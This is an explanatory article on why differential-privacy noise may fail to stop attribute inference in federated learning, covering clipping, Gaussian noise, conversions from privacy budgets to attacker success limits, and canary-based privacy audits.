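# Why differential-privacy noise can fail to stop attribute inference in federated learning

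## Federated learning, calibrated noise and attribute inference

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many places without collecting the data in one place. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on the data they hold and send back only the changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a computation can reveal about any one participant, and engineers usually meet it by adding random noise. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker guesses an unknown characteristic of a participant, such as sex, ethnicity or accent, from what the training reveals.

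A company can train a model to recognise emotion in speech on people's phones without any recording leaving a phone. Someone who can read the changes to the model that a phone sends back may still be able to infer its owner's sex. *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning* (Feng, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack of this kind. The attacker needs none of the owner's recordings. Instead, the attacker simulates the training on public collections of emotional speech that list the speakers' sex, keeps the changes each simulated phone produces, and trains a classifier to tell men's changes from women's. The attacker then runs the classifier on the changes from the owner's phone.

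Men's and women's voices differ, so they can change a speech emotion model's parameters in different ways, even though the model isn't trained to identify sex. Noise can hide that difference, but whether it does depends on how much noise engineers add, where they add it, and what they calibrate it to hide.

### One round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds, and a central server coordinates them. The participants are the clients, each of them either one person's device or an institution with many people's records. One round goes like this:

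1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters, w.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error, and makes that change. After one or more passes through its data, client k has its own parameters, w_k.
3. The client sends back w_k. Anyone who knows w can subtract it to get the client's update, Δ_k = w_k − w.
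4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples. If client k has n_k examples and the chosen clients have n in total, the new parameters are w + Σ (n_k/n) Δ_k. The next round starts from there.

An update can never contain more information about the data than the data themselves, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But they also noted that if a text model's input is a list of the words that occur, the non-zero entries of a one-step update show exactly which words the user typed. Extracting such information from larger and denser models' updates is harder but not impossible.

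How much an observer can read depends on their access, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, sorts attackers on that basis. Whoever controls the server can inspect every message from every client in every round, so they can read Ines's own update unless it has further protection. A server that does this while following the procedure faithfully is usually called "honest but curious". *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, by Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), assumes such a server, which compares the speech recogniser it sent out with the one that came back.

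Another client sees less, because it receives only the shared model in the rounds it joins and never receives Ines's update separately. It can subtract one round's model from the next to recover the average of everybody's updates. That average blends thousands of people's updates in a large federation, but if there are only two hospitals, either one can subtract its own share to get the other's.

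An eavesdropper on the network should see only encrypted traffic, so *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) considers only insiders as attackers. If the encryption fails, the eavesdropper sees what passes over the tapped connection. A user of the finished model can query it and study its outputs or, with full control of a device that runs it, read its parameters. In both cases, the user sees only the combined result of all the training rounds, not individual updates.

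Some systems have moved away from this design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for training its Android keyboard models. Phones upload the training data in encrypted form. Protected server hardware, whose contents even the operator should not be able to read, decrypts the data, trains the model and adds the noise. As long as that protection holds, a curious operator has no individual updates to inspect, but anyone with access to the released model can still study it.

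### What clipping and noise guarantee

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same procedure. One run uses a dataset D and the other a neighbouring dataset D′, which differs from D in one privacy unit. The privacy unit is the thing to hide: a single record, or everything that one person or client contributes. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

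Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let D include Ines's recordings and D′ leave them out. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to answer "woman". With δ at zero, including her recordings can make such a result at most e^ε times as likely as leaving them out. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped, so including them cannot make the result less likely by more than the same factor. That factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. A budget of 8 is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a budget of 1, though turning these factors into a limit on correct guesses takes a further calculation.

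The δ allows for results that break the ratio. It must be tiny, because a procedure that published each person's data in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to combine differential privacy with cryptography, give the usual rule for machine learning that δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. But Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, used δ = 0.5 when they tested noise against the attack that infers speakers' sex. At that value, a procedure that published a client's data in full half the time could satisfy the definition.

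To reach a guarantee of this form, engineers first have to limit what one client can do to the result. A raw update can be of any length, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to cover it. Clipping solves this by shrinking any update longer than a set length C:

Δ ← Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖),

where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length. With C = 1, an update of length 5 keeps its direction and loses four-fifths of its length. Now add up the clipped updates with equal weights. Ines's presence or absence changes the sum by at most C. (Replacing her data with somebody else's could change it by 2C, since the two updates might point in opposite directions.)

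The next step is to add Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve, to every coordinate of the sum. Its standard deviation is σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, show why this works even for a model with millions of parameters. Only one direction matters, the one in which Ines's update moves the sum. In every other direction the two runs have identical noise and an identical centre. Along that one direction, an attacker has to tell apart two bell curves of width σC whose centres lie at most C apart. The separation between them, in standard deviations, is

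μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ.

Doubling the noise multiplier halves the separation. The separation does not depend on the clipping length, but that length still affects accuracy, because tight clipping distorts the updates and loose clipping requires more noise.

Far out in the tails, the ratio between the heights of two such curves grows without limit, so Gaussian noise never meets the definition with δ at zero. The δ has to absorb the tail. For a separation μ, the smallest δ that goes with a given ε is

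δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. A separation of 1 yields ε = 4 with δ of about 0.00005. The very same noise also yields ε = 1 with δ of about 0.13, so an ε without its δ means little.

Training repeats the procedure many times, and the privacy losses accumulate. If Ines takes part in T rounds with fresh noise in each, her total separation is √T/σ. With σ = 5, that is 0.2 after one round and 1 after 25. No calculation an attacker later performs on the noisy results can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

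Clipping alone does little to protect Ines, because the direction of her update still reflects her woman's voice. Her protection has to come from the noise, which stays the same size however many clients join. A pattern shared by a thousand updates adds up a thousandfold and stands out above the noise, while anything specific to Ines stays below it. This is why a model can learn despite the noise, and also why a pattern shared by a whole group can survive it.

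The protection also depends on who adds the noise. With local noise, each client perturbs its update before sending it, so even the server sees only the noisy version. With central noise, the server adds it after combining the updates, which protects Ines from people who see the released model but not from the server. Local noise causes more error. In a simple count over n people, its error grows with √n, while the error from central noise stays constant, as Capano and colleagues note.

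Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In one version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. The sum is exact, so secure aggregation without noise doesn't limit what the sum or the final model reveals. Engineers can combine secure aggregation with noise by having each client add a share too small to protect it alone. In the sum, these shares amount to the noise a trusted server would have added.

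### What an observer might infer

Attribute inference is one of several attacks on the same material, and a defence against one may not stop another. Suppose Ines has 200 recordings on her phone.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether Ines's recordings were in the training data. The definition of differential privacy fits this problem closely because it compares a dataset that includes her with one that doesn't, which are the two cases the attacker has to tell apart.

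In attribute inference, an attacker tries to learn a trait of a participant, such as whether Ines is a woman or speaks with a foreign accent. Her participation may not be secret, since the server knows which phones it chose. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, by Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, describes attackers who combine the messages exchanged in training with public information. The idea came from outside federated learning. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces it to a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, where an attacker who knew a patient's background and predicted dose could infer the patient's genetic markers.

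*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) uses "attribute inference" only for inferring a field inside the record, such as a missing entry in a medical file. It uses "property" for something like a speaker's sex, which is present in the voice but is not a field in the data. The speech researchers call that an attribute too. Their wider usage is convenient because the noise works the same way on both kinds of information.

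An observer may instead want to learn a fact about the whole collection, such as what share of Ines's 200 recordings sound angry. If the client is a hospital, that fact might be the proportion of its patients with a certain disease, which exposes the hospital without necessarily exposing any one patient. A different goal is to identify the sender of an unnamed update from a short list of candidates, for instance to learn whether it came from Ines.

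In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the recordings themselves. The attacker can start with invented data, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the data until that update matches the real one. A successful reconstruction would also reveal Ines's sex, but an attacker could still infer her sex if reconstruction failed, because inferring a single characteristic takes far less information than reconstructing a recording. Averaging over her 200 recordings obscures the details of each one but preserves her voice, which they all share.

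An attacker can guess some attributes correctly without any information from training. For example, anyone who knows Ines's first name can guess her sex without seeing an update. Filling in a missing characteristic from known ones is called imputation, and both Li and colleagues and *Robust Privacy* warn that apparent attribute inference may be only imputation. An attack's success is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline, the success of someone who guesses without seeing the model or the update.

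### Three meanings of leakage beyond the bound

A differential-privacy bound is a theorem, so if engineers have computed it correctly for the question at hand, no attack can exceed it except through faulty code or a lucky run of guesses. When researchers report that an attribute leaked despite the noise, there are three possible explanations.

The differential-privacy bound may be too loose to prevent the leak. At ε = 8, Ines's data can make a revealing result up to about 3,000 times more likely, so an attacker could infer her sex from that result without violating the guarantee. A smaller privacy budget would limit the leak but make the model less accurate.

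The privacy bound may not cover the attack. Suppose the engineers chose a single recording as the privacy unit, with ε = 0.1. Ines's sex is audible in all 200 of her recordings, and for a change to all of them at once the basic guarantee weakens to ε = 20, which is no practical protection. A method's label may not match its privacy unit. The 2022 speech paper has "user-level" in its title but defines neighbouring datasets as differing by one sample. The bound can also fail to match the attack if it covers adding or removing Ines but the attacker wants to know which of two versions of her is in the data, or if it covers the released model but the attacker is reading updates on the server.

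The inference may also lie outside the guarantee. Suppose a study of the finished model links a way of pronouncing vowels to a region, and somebody applies this to Ines's voice in a public video. The guess would have worked just as well if she had never taken part. Differential privacy limits the difference that her data make, and here they make almost none. The guarantee does cover her own update, which would not exist without her, so noise added on her phone limits what anyone can learn from it.

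## What a privacy budget promises about guessing an attribute

A privacy budget limits the ratio by which the probability of a result can change when Ines's data change. Converting that ratio into how often an attacker could name her sex correctly depends on how well the attacker could guess without the model, and on the kind of noise.

### Two equally likely values

Suppose an attacker knows everything about Ines's recordings except whether the voice is a woman's or a man's, and thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that the privacy budget (ε, δ) covers replacing one version of the recordings with the other, which not every published budget does.

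Whatever method the attacker uses, some results of the training lead to the answer "woman" and all others to "man". Let p be the probability of the answer "woman" when the voice is a woman's, and q the probability of the same answer when it is a man's. The attacker is right with probability p in one case and 1 − q in the other, so the success rate is

s = ½(p + 1 − q).

Differential privacy restricts both answers:

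p ≤ e^ε · q + δ,

1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ.

Add the two lines. The left side becomes 2s. On the right, q + 1 − p equals 2 − 2s, so 2s ≤ e^ε(2 − 2s) + 2δ. Solving for s gives the classic limit:

s ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

With a negligible δ, the limit is about 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and over 99.99% at ε = 10. A procedure with a budget of 10 can therefore satisfy its guarantee even if an attacker guesses wrong only once in 22,000 attempts. A large δ also raises the limit. At the δ of 0.5 from the 2022 speech experiments, it would be 75% even with ε = 0.

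A simple procedure reaches the limit. Suppose Ines's phone sends only her sex, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false one otherwise. The two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, so the procedure satisfies the definition with δ at zero, and an attacker who takes the message as true will be right as often as the formula permits. Proving a lower limit therefore requires more information about the noise than ε alone.

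### From one ratio to a whole curve

Gaussian noise behaves very differently from that phone because its most revealing results are rare. According to the conversion tables in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026), noise with a separation of μ = 1 satisfies ε = 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. The classic formula then limits an attacker's accuracy to 98.8%, but if μ covers the swap, no attacker can be right more than 69% of the time.

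The trade-off curve keeps the information that a single ε throws away. An attacker who tests whether the voice is a woman's can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is answering "woman" for a man, and a miss, which is answering "man" for a woman. Fewer false alarms mean more misses. For each false-alarm rate α, the curve f gives the lowest miss rate f(α) that any attacker can reach. Under perfect privacy f(α) = 1 − α, which random answers would achieve, and with no privacy at all f is zero. One (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a curve made of straight lines,

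f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)},

while the curve for Gaussian noise is smooth and lies on or above these lines for every pair that the noise satisfies.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that an attacker's success rate is at most

1 − f(baseline).

The baseline is the success rate of the best blind guess, which is the most likely value given what the attacker already knows. Since 1 − f(α) is the highest detection rate at a false-alarm rate of α, the rule treats the baseline as a false-alarm rate and uses the corresponding detection rate as the limit. The same expression limits attempts to single out a person or reconstruct a record.

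The proof is short:

1. Fix one possible version of Ines's data, z, and consider the event that the attacker names z's attribute correctly. The attacker works only from the result of the training, so the curve applies to this event too. Its probability when the data contain z is at most 1 − f(x), where x is its probability when the data omit z or contain some other fixed record instead.
2. Average over all the versions z that Ines's data might take, weighted by their likelihood. The function 1 − f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average x.
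3. That average x is the success rate of a guess based on training that never used z. Such a guess can't beat the best blind guess. Because 1 − f never falls as its argument rises, putting the baseline in place of x can only raise the limit.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure, every record except one, and the probabilities of the missing record's possible values. If the privacy unit is a client, "every record except one" means the complete data of all the other phones. No real attacker knows that much, but an attacker who knows less about the same target can't do better, so the limit still holds.

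Assuming that the attacker knows the other records also raises the baseline, because whatever those records teach about people like Ines counts as prior knowledge. An attacker without them starts from a lower baseline and may learn the same patterns from the model. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on disclosure from synthetic data, points out that differential privacy does not directly limit this kind of inference. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) drops the assumption that the other records are known. It treats the whole dataset as a random draw and bounds the attacker's success in terms of what prior information alone would achieve.

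### Gaussian noise at different baselines

For Gaussian noise with separation μ, the limit becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ),

where Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A baseline of 50% corresponds to the point 0. Adding μ = 1 moves it to 1, and 84% of the area lies to the left of that. A baseline of 1% corresponds to −2.33, which moves to −1.33, with 9% of the area to its left.

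| Best blind guess | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 24% |

At μ = 3, the noise guarantees almost no protection for an evenly split attribute, and even an attacker whose initial chance of guessing correctly is 1% could be right three times out of four.

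For an attribute with only two values, Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter upper limit on the attacker's accuracy, provided that the curve covers swapping one value for the other. With Gaussian noise and equal odds, this limit is Φ(μ/2), or 69% at μ = 1. The attacker does best by setting the threshold halfway between the two bell curves. The general limit of 84% is the share of women an attacker can identify if they also wrongly label half of all men as women. That attacker would be right only 67% of the time overall.

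The same noise thus has three correct limits on an attacker's accuracy: 98.8% from ε and δ, 84% from the general theorem and 69% from the result for two values. At μ = 2, where ε is about 10, the limits are over 99.99%, 98% and 84%. So a budget that looks worthless by the classic formula can still leave an attacker with a real chance of guessing wrong.

Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that some non-trivial cases reach the general limit, and at least one simple case does. If μ = 1 covers only adding or removing Ines, her two possible updates can point in opposite directions and lie a distance of 2 apart. The best attacker is then right 84% of the time, which equals the limit.

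### Why rarity changes the risk

Evidence multiplies odds, and the same evidence has less effect on the probability of something that was unlikely to begin with. With δ at zero, Bayes's rule gives

odds after seeing the result ≤ e^ε · odds before.

At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. Even odds become at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. Odds of 1 to 99 become at most 2.7 to 99, or just under 3%.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, propose that the people responsible for the data decide what odds of an attacker learning a sensitive value they would tolerate, then convert those odds into a budget, ε. Suppose they want a 1% suspicion never to grow beyond 10%. The odds may then rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11, which corresponds to ε ≈ 2.4. Under the same budget, an attacker who started at 50% could reach 92%.

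The 1% row of the table describes a case like guessing which of a hundred equally likely home towns a person comes from, so it can mislead when applied to rare diseases. If a disease affects 1% of people, guessing "healthy" for everyone is right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy can then rise by at most one percentage point, but the model could still expose some of the people who have the disease.

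Detection rates show this risk better. Suppose a guarantee of μ = 1 covers changing one person's record between sick and healthy, and an attacker targets 10,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. If the attacker wrongly flags 1% of the healthy people, or 99, they can correctly flag at most about 9 of the sick. A flagged person then has about an 8.5% probability of being sick, up from 1%.

If the attacker applies the same rule to 10,000 people, half of them women, it labels up to 462 women and 50 men as women, so up to 90% of those labels are right. The 69% limit at μ = 1 is an average over everyone, and an attacker who skips doubtful cases can be far more accurate on the rest. According to Kulynych and Honkela, an attacker who detects only 1% of the positive cases can be right up to 96% of the time when the two possibilities are equally common.

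A single worst-case figure hides these differences. At μ = 1, the general limit permits a gain of at most 38 percentage points over the baseline, reached when the baseline is 31%. Adding 38 points to every baseline would give a limit of 39% for an attacker who starts at 1%, more than four times the curve's 9.2%, and a limit above 100% for one who starts at 99%. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) argues generally for replacing such single gaps with a curve, because a gap is loose or meaningless for rare events.

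### The census and the cost of a loose conversion

The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 data with differential privacy, using ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the state-level release. For this same level of noise, Kulynych and colleagues compared three upper limits on how far attribute inference could improve on the best blind guess, each taken at the baseline where the improvement is largest. A standard analysis gives a limit of over 99 percentage points. A finer analysis with Rényi differential privacy, which tracks a kind of average of the privacy loss, gives 73 points, and their own method gives 52.

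They also consider a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and put the possible gain below 0.001 percentage points. That is less reassuring than it looks, because answering "healthy" every time is already right in 99.99% of cases, so no attack could gain more than 0.01 points even if the bureau had added no noise. The figure fits the limit for two-valued attributes. The general limit allows a larger gain for an attacker who has to pick one of 10,000 equally likely values. Under Gaussian noise with μ of about 1.4, which has the same worst-case gain of 52 points, this attacker's success rate could rise by one percentage point, from 0.01% to about 1%, which is a hundredfold increase.

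A loose conversion leads engineers to add more noise than they need for a given level of risk. Kulynych and colleagues found that their limit allows about 20% less noise than the Rényi analysis at the same level of risk. They tested the effect on GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They capped the gain for any attacker at 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. The model classified 52% of the texts correctly with the noise required under the Rényi analysis, barely better than chance, and 70% with the noise required under the new limit.

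The improvement depends on the task. For a model sorting small images into ten classes, with a target of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. In a simulated system that answers statistical questions about a dataset, the new limit allowed 15 questions instead of 5 before an attacker with a 10% baseline could gain 20 points. The tighter calculation did not make an attack harder in any of these cases. It lets engineers add less noise, which reduces protection, and still prove that the remaining protection meets their target.

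### What to subtract from an attacker's success

The limits so far are on success rates or on gains over the best blind guess, but researchers also use other measures. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024) surveyed the known limits for membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*. They found that the limits were not comparable, because some applied to a raw probability of success and others to a difference between two probabilities. The table gives the main ones for δ = 0, where κ is the success rate of the best blind guess and m is the number of possible values.

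| What the limit applies to | Limit | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: detection rate minus false-alarm rate, earliest result | e^ε − 1 | 172 points, so no limit |
| The same, later result | 1 − e^(−ε) | 63 points |
| The same, current result | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | 46 points |
| Exact reconstruction: success rate, earlier result | κ · e^ε | 136% for κ = 50%, so no limit |
| The same, new result | the smaller of κ · e^ε and κ · (1 + (m − 1)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)) | 73% for two equally likely values |
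| Attribute with equally likely values: gain over non-participants, new result | the smaller of (e^ε − 1)/m and ((m − 1)/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | 23 points for m = 2, 17 for m = 10 |

According to the survey, the limit on attribute inference available before this work applied only to attackers who fill in each possible value and run a membership attack on the completed record. The new limit covers any strategy. For two equally likely values, it matches the classic formula, since 50% plus 23 points is 73%.

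Guerra-Balboa and colleagues do not prove that their limits are the lowest possible, and the limits are not the lowest when the attribute has more than two possible values. With ten equally likely values and ε = 1, they limit the success rate to 27%, while the rule about odds limits it to 23%. Their new results also require a budget that covers substitution and a δ of zero, so they do not apply directly to Gaussian noise.

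The survey's main criticism is that raw success rates also count inferences that would work without the person's data. If an attacker learns from a model trained on medical records that 90% of smokers have cancer, inferring cancer from smoking will be right 90% of the time, even for smokers who never gave their data. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues therefore subtract the success rate the same attack would have if someone else's record replaced the target's in the training data.

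Comparing an attack's success on participants with its success on non-participants can give a different result from comparing it with the best blind guess. For example, 99% of people might share a trait, while an attack infers it correctly for 95% of participants and 90% of non-participants. The attack has extracted something from the training, because it does 5 points better on participants, even though it does 4 points worse on them than always guessing the common value. Kulynych and colleagues show that the bound 1 − f(baseline) also holds when the baseline is the attack's success on non-participants, as long as the curve f covers substitution.

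At ε = 1, when the two possible answers are equally likely, an attacker who reaches the limit guesses correctly 73% of the time. The same result can be reported as a gain of 23 percentage points over a coin toss or as a detection rate 46 points above the false-alarm rate.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues suggest that engineers who use their measure can choose a larger ε at the same risk. This is only partly convincing, because capping the success rate at 73% is the same requirement as capping the gain over a coin toss at 23 percentage points, and both need the same amount of noise. Their measure does help engineers set a target that reflects the baseline. If nobody may gain more than 20 points, their formula permits an ε of about 3 for an attribute with a hundred equally likely values, but only about 0.85 for one with two.

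Engineers therefore need a realistic baseline, which depends on the attacker. In an example from Kulynych and colleagues, an attacker tries to infer whether a patient has HIV. A marketer who targets nobody in particular might know only how common HIV is in the population, while a journalist could look up the patient's age and background and start from a better guess. Assuming too low a baseline can make a release look safer than it is, so Kulynych and colleagues want the choice justified openly. Where the stakes are high, they recommend using the attacker's largest gain at any baseline instead.

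### What is possible and what attackers do

All these limits describe the best possible attack on the most revealing pair of datasets. The noise is scaled to the largest difference that clipping permits, but a woman's update and an otherwise identical man's update may be much closer together. If the permitted difference gives μ = 1 and the actual difference is a tenth of that, the separation is only 0.1, and even an attacker who knew everything else would guess correctly 52% of the time instead of 69%.

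Real attackers usually know even less, and their results often fall well below the limit. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which budgets above 10 stopped practical reconstruction attacks, but also audits in which membership attacks by very well-informed attackers came close to the theoretical maximum.

If an attack succeeds 55% of the time under a limit of 95%, the model may reveal little about the attribute, or a better attack may exist.

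## How leakage is measured, and why attacks often fall below the bound

Researchers narrow this uncertainty with audits. They attack a training procedure under controlled conditions and calculate the smallest value its real ε could have, given the attack's success. Most audits use membership inference, because the auditors decide which examples go into the training data and therefore know the right answers.

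### An audit step by step

The method that Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea describe in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) goes like this for a single planted example:

1. Choose an example to plant. Researchers call it a canary, and they usually make it unlike the rest of the data so that its effect stands out.
2. Train the model hundreds of times with the canary and hundreds of times without it, with fresh noise each time.
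3. Give every finished model a score, such as how well it fits the canary, and answer "present" if the score passes a threshold.
4. Count the false alarms ("present" for a model trained without the canary) and the misses ("absent" for a model trained with it).
5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for each error rate, since a few hundred runs give only a rough idea of it. The usual Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced the count.
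6. Convert the two limits into an ε. If the false-alarm rate is at most α and the miss rate at most β, the definition of differential privacy gives

ε ≥ max{ln((1 − δ − β)/α), ln((1 − δ − α)/β)}.

The auditor has to set the threshold before the final count, because choosing it afterward to fit the counts would exaggerate the leakage. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits user-level privacy, sets the threshold on a separate calibration split.

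In a made-up example, an auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and the attack produces 100 misses (20%) and 50 false alarms (10%). With 95% confidence that both limits hold, the true miss rate is at most 23.8% and the true false-alarm rate is at most 13.0%. If δ is negligible, the first expression gives ln(0.762/0.130) = 1.77 and the second gives 1.30, so the real ε is at least 1.77.

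If the engineers had claimed ε = 1, their code or proof would contain a mistake, or their budget would cover a different change to the data than the one the auditor made. If they had claimed ε = 8, the audit would be consistent with their claim, and the real value could be anywhere from 1.77 to 8.

The number of runs limits the ε an audit can demonstrate. Even if the attacker in this example had made no mistakes, 500 runs of each kind could not rule out error rates of 0.7%, so the audit would show an ε of only 4.9. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that the cap is 4.54 at 99% confidence. A flawless attacker would need about 11,000 runs of each kind to demonstrate ε = 8.

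A weak attack also produces a low estimate of leakage, however much noise was added, so a low estimate doesn't show that a model is safe. Jagielski and colleagues ran a standard attack on a model that classified pictures of clothing. They had trained it with clipping but no noise, so it had no formal protection and its true ε was infinite, yet the ε estimated from the attack was at most 0.11.

### How stronger attacks closed the gap

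Jayaraman and Evans (2019) made the first large comparison of theory with attacks in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*. They trained models on small photographs and on shopping records, with stated privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 1,000, and tested each on 10,000 training records and 10,000 others. They measured leakage as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which cannot exceed 1. The early bound on this difference, e^ε − 1, passes 1 at about ε = 0.7 and rules nothing out beyond that. Yet in their simpler models of the photographs, membership attacks reached only 8 to 10 percentage points at ε = 1,000.

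Jayaraman and Evans's attribute attack gave a similar result. The attacker tried each possible value of a missing entry and kept the one that brought the model's error closest to its average training error. With the simplest way of adding up privacy losses, the attacker's advantage on the photographs was about half a point at ε = 10 and 9 points at ε = 1,000. But the data sets had no entries marked as sensitive, so they picked five at random. For the photographs, these were numerical summaries of the pixels, which have little in common with a person's sex or accent.

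The simple photograph model hardly memorised its data, so noise was not the main reason for the low membership figures either. When Jayaraman and Evans trained it without noise, only 56% of the records the attacker flagged were real members, against 50% for random flagging. Their neural network did memorise its data, and without noise it classified every training photograph correctly but only 17% of new ones. At ε = 1,000, an attacker's advantage against it reached 40 points.

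Later auditors replaced ordinary records with canaries, which are records designed to be easy to detect. Jagielski and colleagues looked for the direction in which a model's parameters vary least and planted examples that push the parameters in that direction, so that their effect remains detectable even after clipping. The resulting lower bounds on ε were within about a factor of ten of the proven ε and about ten times higher than those from earlier attacks.

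Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, closed the rest of the gap between the measured and proven ε. They trained models to read handwritten digits with a proven ε of 2 and tested them against increasingly powerful attackers. The measured ε was far below 2 when the attacker could only query the finished model, but it matched the proven value when the attacker could watch every training step and insert a parameter change of their choice. A better calculation therefore can't lower the bound for this kind of training unless it assumes a weaker attacker.

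Clients in federated learning can insert a parameter change directly, as Nasr and colleagues point out, because they send model updates, whereas participants in ordinary training supply only data. *Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations* (2022) extends the test to noise that clients add themselves. It compares six attackers in federated learning, and the worst-case attack again reached the theoretical limit.

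Ines's update may leak less than a canary does, because an auditor designs the canary to stand out as much as clipping allows.

### Audits during federated training

Federated training can take days or weeks and uses the batteries and data connections of people's phones, so it is impractical to repeat a thousand times for an audit. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) instead estimates the leakage round by round. The attacker is a client that can choose its training data but not its update. It uses public data to simulate the other clients' updates, then adjusts a canary until the canary's update is perpendicular to them. At intervals, the auditors freeze the model, run 100 trial rounds with the canary in about half of them, and guess whether it was present from how far each noisy sum points in its direction. They convert the errors in these guesses into an ε for that round and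 combine the estimates across rounds.

A model trained on photographs of celebrities had a stated ε of 50 but a measured ε of about 6. In single rounds, the measured values were four to five times lower than the theoretical ones. However, with 100 trials, the method could not have measured an ε above 3.89 for a round.

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) measures leakage in a single training run, using canaries that need no special design. The auditors add 1,000 fake clients as canaries, each of which sends an update in a random direction whenever it takes part. In a space with millions of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly perpendicular to each other and to the real updates, so each canary is close to a separate experiment.

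After training, the auditors measure the angle between the final model and each canary. They can derive the distribution of that angle mathematically for canaries that never took part, so they need no further runs. Canaries that took part point slightly more towards the model. The auditors fit a bell curve to the angles of these canaries and calculate the ε that would explain how far it is from the distribution for canaries that never took part. To model an attacker who also sees the noisy combined update from every round, the auditors use the most revealing round for each canary and compare the results with those for another 1,000 canaries kept out of training.

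They tested the method on a model that predicts the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Training ran for 2,048 rounds, and each of the 341,000 clients took part in one. They also tested it on handwritten characters from 3,383 people, who each took part five times.

| Data | Stated ε | Estimate, every round visible | Strict lower limit | Estimate, final model only | Strict lower limit |
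|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | no noise | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| Forum posts | 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Forum posts | 30 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Handwriting | 33.8 | 17.9 | 2.87 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Handwriting | 12.0 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The strict limits are calculated by counting errors, as in an ordinary audit, and with 1,000 canaries they can't exceed about 6.24. The estimates rely on the fitted curves instead, so they have no such cap, but they also aren't lower limits. The estimate of 382 in the second row therefore doesn't contradict the stated 300. Andrew and colleagues also warn against reading a low estimate as a formal bound. It is evidence only that an attacker using this particular method would struggle.

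The low figures for the final model also depend on how it was trained. Nasr and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, the final model leaked almost as much as all the earlier versions together. In the forum experiment, each canary took part in only one round, and the updates and noise from up to 2,047 other rounds probably masked its effect on the final model.

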